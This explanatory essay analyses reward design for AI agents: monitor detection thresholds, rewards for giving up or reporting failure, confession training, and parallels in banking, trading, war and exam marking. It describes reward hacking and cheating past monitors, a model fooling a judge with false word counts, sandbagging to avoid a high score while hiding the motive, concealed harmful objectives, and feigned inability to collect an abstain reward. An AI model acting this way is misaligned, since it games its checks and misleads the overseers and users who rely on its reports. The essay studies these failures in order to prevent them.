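If a monitor cancels the credit for 40% of successful cheats, cheating is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is still more than the 0.3 for giving up. If it cancels 60%, cheating is worth 0.24 and the agent gives up. The break-even rate is 50%, and the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested on software repairs fell on both sides of it. A further penalty for detected cheats would help. If the monitor catches 40% of all cheats, successful or not, the penalty would have to be above 0.15 to deter cheating.

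This reward also has a drawback when nobody is cheating. An agent that gets 0.3 for giving up will abandon every honest attempt with less than a 30% chance of success. Over 100 tasks with a 25% chance each, the user loses 25 successes on average, which is a poor trade if failed attempts do no harm.

The developer could instead give a reward of 0.3 to an agent that tries, fails and says so. The 25% task is then worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, so the agent attempts it. But an agent whose cheat visibly fails can also report failure and get 0.3. On the 5% task, an honest attempt is worth 0.335 and a cheat with 60% detection is worth 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.36, so the agent cheats again. Preventing this would take a detection rate above 64%. Rewarding reported failure is also possible only if the agent can tell that it has failed, as when a program fails its tests. A model that gives a wrong date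 usually has no such signal.

### Admitting it afterwards

A different approach is to reward the agent for honestly describing what it did, whatever that was. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers train a model to write a second output after its answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. The reward for this confession depends only on honesty. The model keeps the reward it earned for the original answer, even if it admits to cheating.

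The two rewards need to be separate because otherwise lying can earn more than confessing. Suppose cheating earned 0.6, an accepted confession earns 0.5, and a false denial earns the same 0.5 if it fools the judge, which happens half the time. With separate rewards, confessing gives 1.1 and lying gives 0.85 on average. If a confession cancelled the first reward, confessing would give 0.5 and lying would still give 0.85. Because the rewards are separate, confession training does not discourage the original cheat. But a confession does warn the user, which would have been useful in the wallet incident.

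Barak and colleagues expect models to confess honestly because admitting a cheat is easier than inventing a convincing denial, and easier for a judge to check. They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences, so the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The judge's accuracy on the confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the researchers used the same judge to train the confessions.

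Confessions are less reliable about motives. In a test of sandbagging, or feigned inability, the model had read that a high score would prevent its release. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to avoid a high score, so it appeared to become less honest on this test. Models were also more likely to leave out failures caused by confusion than deliberate ones. A model may also answer truthfully about every rule on the list when the list omits the one that matters.

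Li (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, and found that this honesty can carry over to quite different situations. The models then performed tasks in which their instructions gave them a harmful objective and told them to conceal it. Questioning the trained models identified these objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.98 out of 1, while the untrained model lied and scored 0. A model that learned to cheat through its own training, rather than being instructed to, may find it harder to recognise what it did or have more reason to hide it.

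### Human rules that remove the gamble

Several human institutions use the same idea of making it better to stop early than to gamble. The evidence that they work is uneven.

Regulators can close a weak bank while it still has some equity. The FDIC's estimate for the thrifts suggests that closing them early would have avoided most of the cost of the crisis, although gambling was not its only cause. The 1991 law that made American regulators restrict weakly capitalised banks is a more direct test. Banks rebuilt their capital faster afterwards, but this did not last. Banks may also gamble to stay above a capital requirement, as some Japanese banks did by keeping failing borrowers in business.

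A loss limit makes a trader close a position once it has lost a set amount. Stopping Leeson a month earlier would have saved Barings most of its loss, but a limit works only on losses that managers can see, and Leeson hid his. Traders also have a reason to hide a loss if reaching the limit would end their careers. Imas found that people take less risk once they have paid a loss, so a gentler rule might be to make traders settle their losses often.

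A leader who is losing a war might accept a safe exit, such as exile with a guarantee against prosecution. In Goemans and Fey's model, the trailing leader can keep office with probability 0.3 by gambling, so he should accept any exit worth more than 30% of the value of office. The same rule applies to an AI model that earns 0.3 by abstaining. Leaders who expected to leave office by regular means were no more likely to start conflicts, which fits this idea, but the finding comes from comparing very different countries. A successor can also break the promise, and a guarantee that covers every leader weakens the threat of punishment, which deters reckless wars in Downs and Rocke's model.

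Negative marking in exams is the closest human parallel to the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues list several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT among the tests that have used it, but give no evidence of how well it worked. Suppose a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A blind guess then averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points, so a student who can rule out even one option should answer. A student who weighs losses as heavily as Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 value function implies would need to be about 40% sure, and would skip many questions worth answering. A pass mark on the whole exam has the opposite effect. A candidate who is one point short on the last question should guess however large the penalty, because failing by more makes no difference.

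### Impossible tasks and hard ones

The ideal rule would reward stopping only on tasks that the agent cannot do. The agent would then have no reason to give up on a task it has a 25% chance of completing. In training, developers can create impossible tasks, as Liu and colleagues did with their pairs, so they know in advance which tasks should end in a refusal.

In other cases, the grader has to work out which tasks are impossible. Wei and colleagues classed a question as beyond a model's knowledge if all 256 of its attempts were wrong. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time would still be classed this way about 8% of the time. That error is harmless for a short question, but few developers could run 256 attempts at a task that takes an agent several hours. The result also applies only to that model, since a task it always fails may be easy for another.

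Repeated attempts also reveal little if the agent isn't trying. Suppose an agent can do a task 80% of the time, but the penalty for the computing it needs is 0.6 of the reward for success. Trying then earns 0.2 on average, so the agent does better by claiming that it can't do the task and collecting 0.3. Forcing an answer, as Che and colleagues did, exposes a model that has become too cautious but not one that gives wrong answers on purpose. Comparing the agent's results when it is and isn't rewarded for stopping would be a better check, provided that the agent doesn't know which results the developer will compare.

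A grader who wrongly thinks a task is possible creates the opposite problem. ExploitGym's developers made some tasks unsolvable by accident, so if OpenAI had rewarded stopping only on tasks it believed were impossible, the blocked agents that honestly reported failure would still have received no reward.
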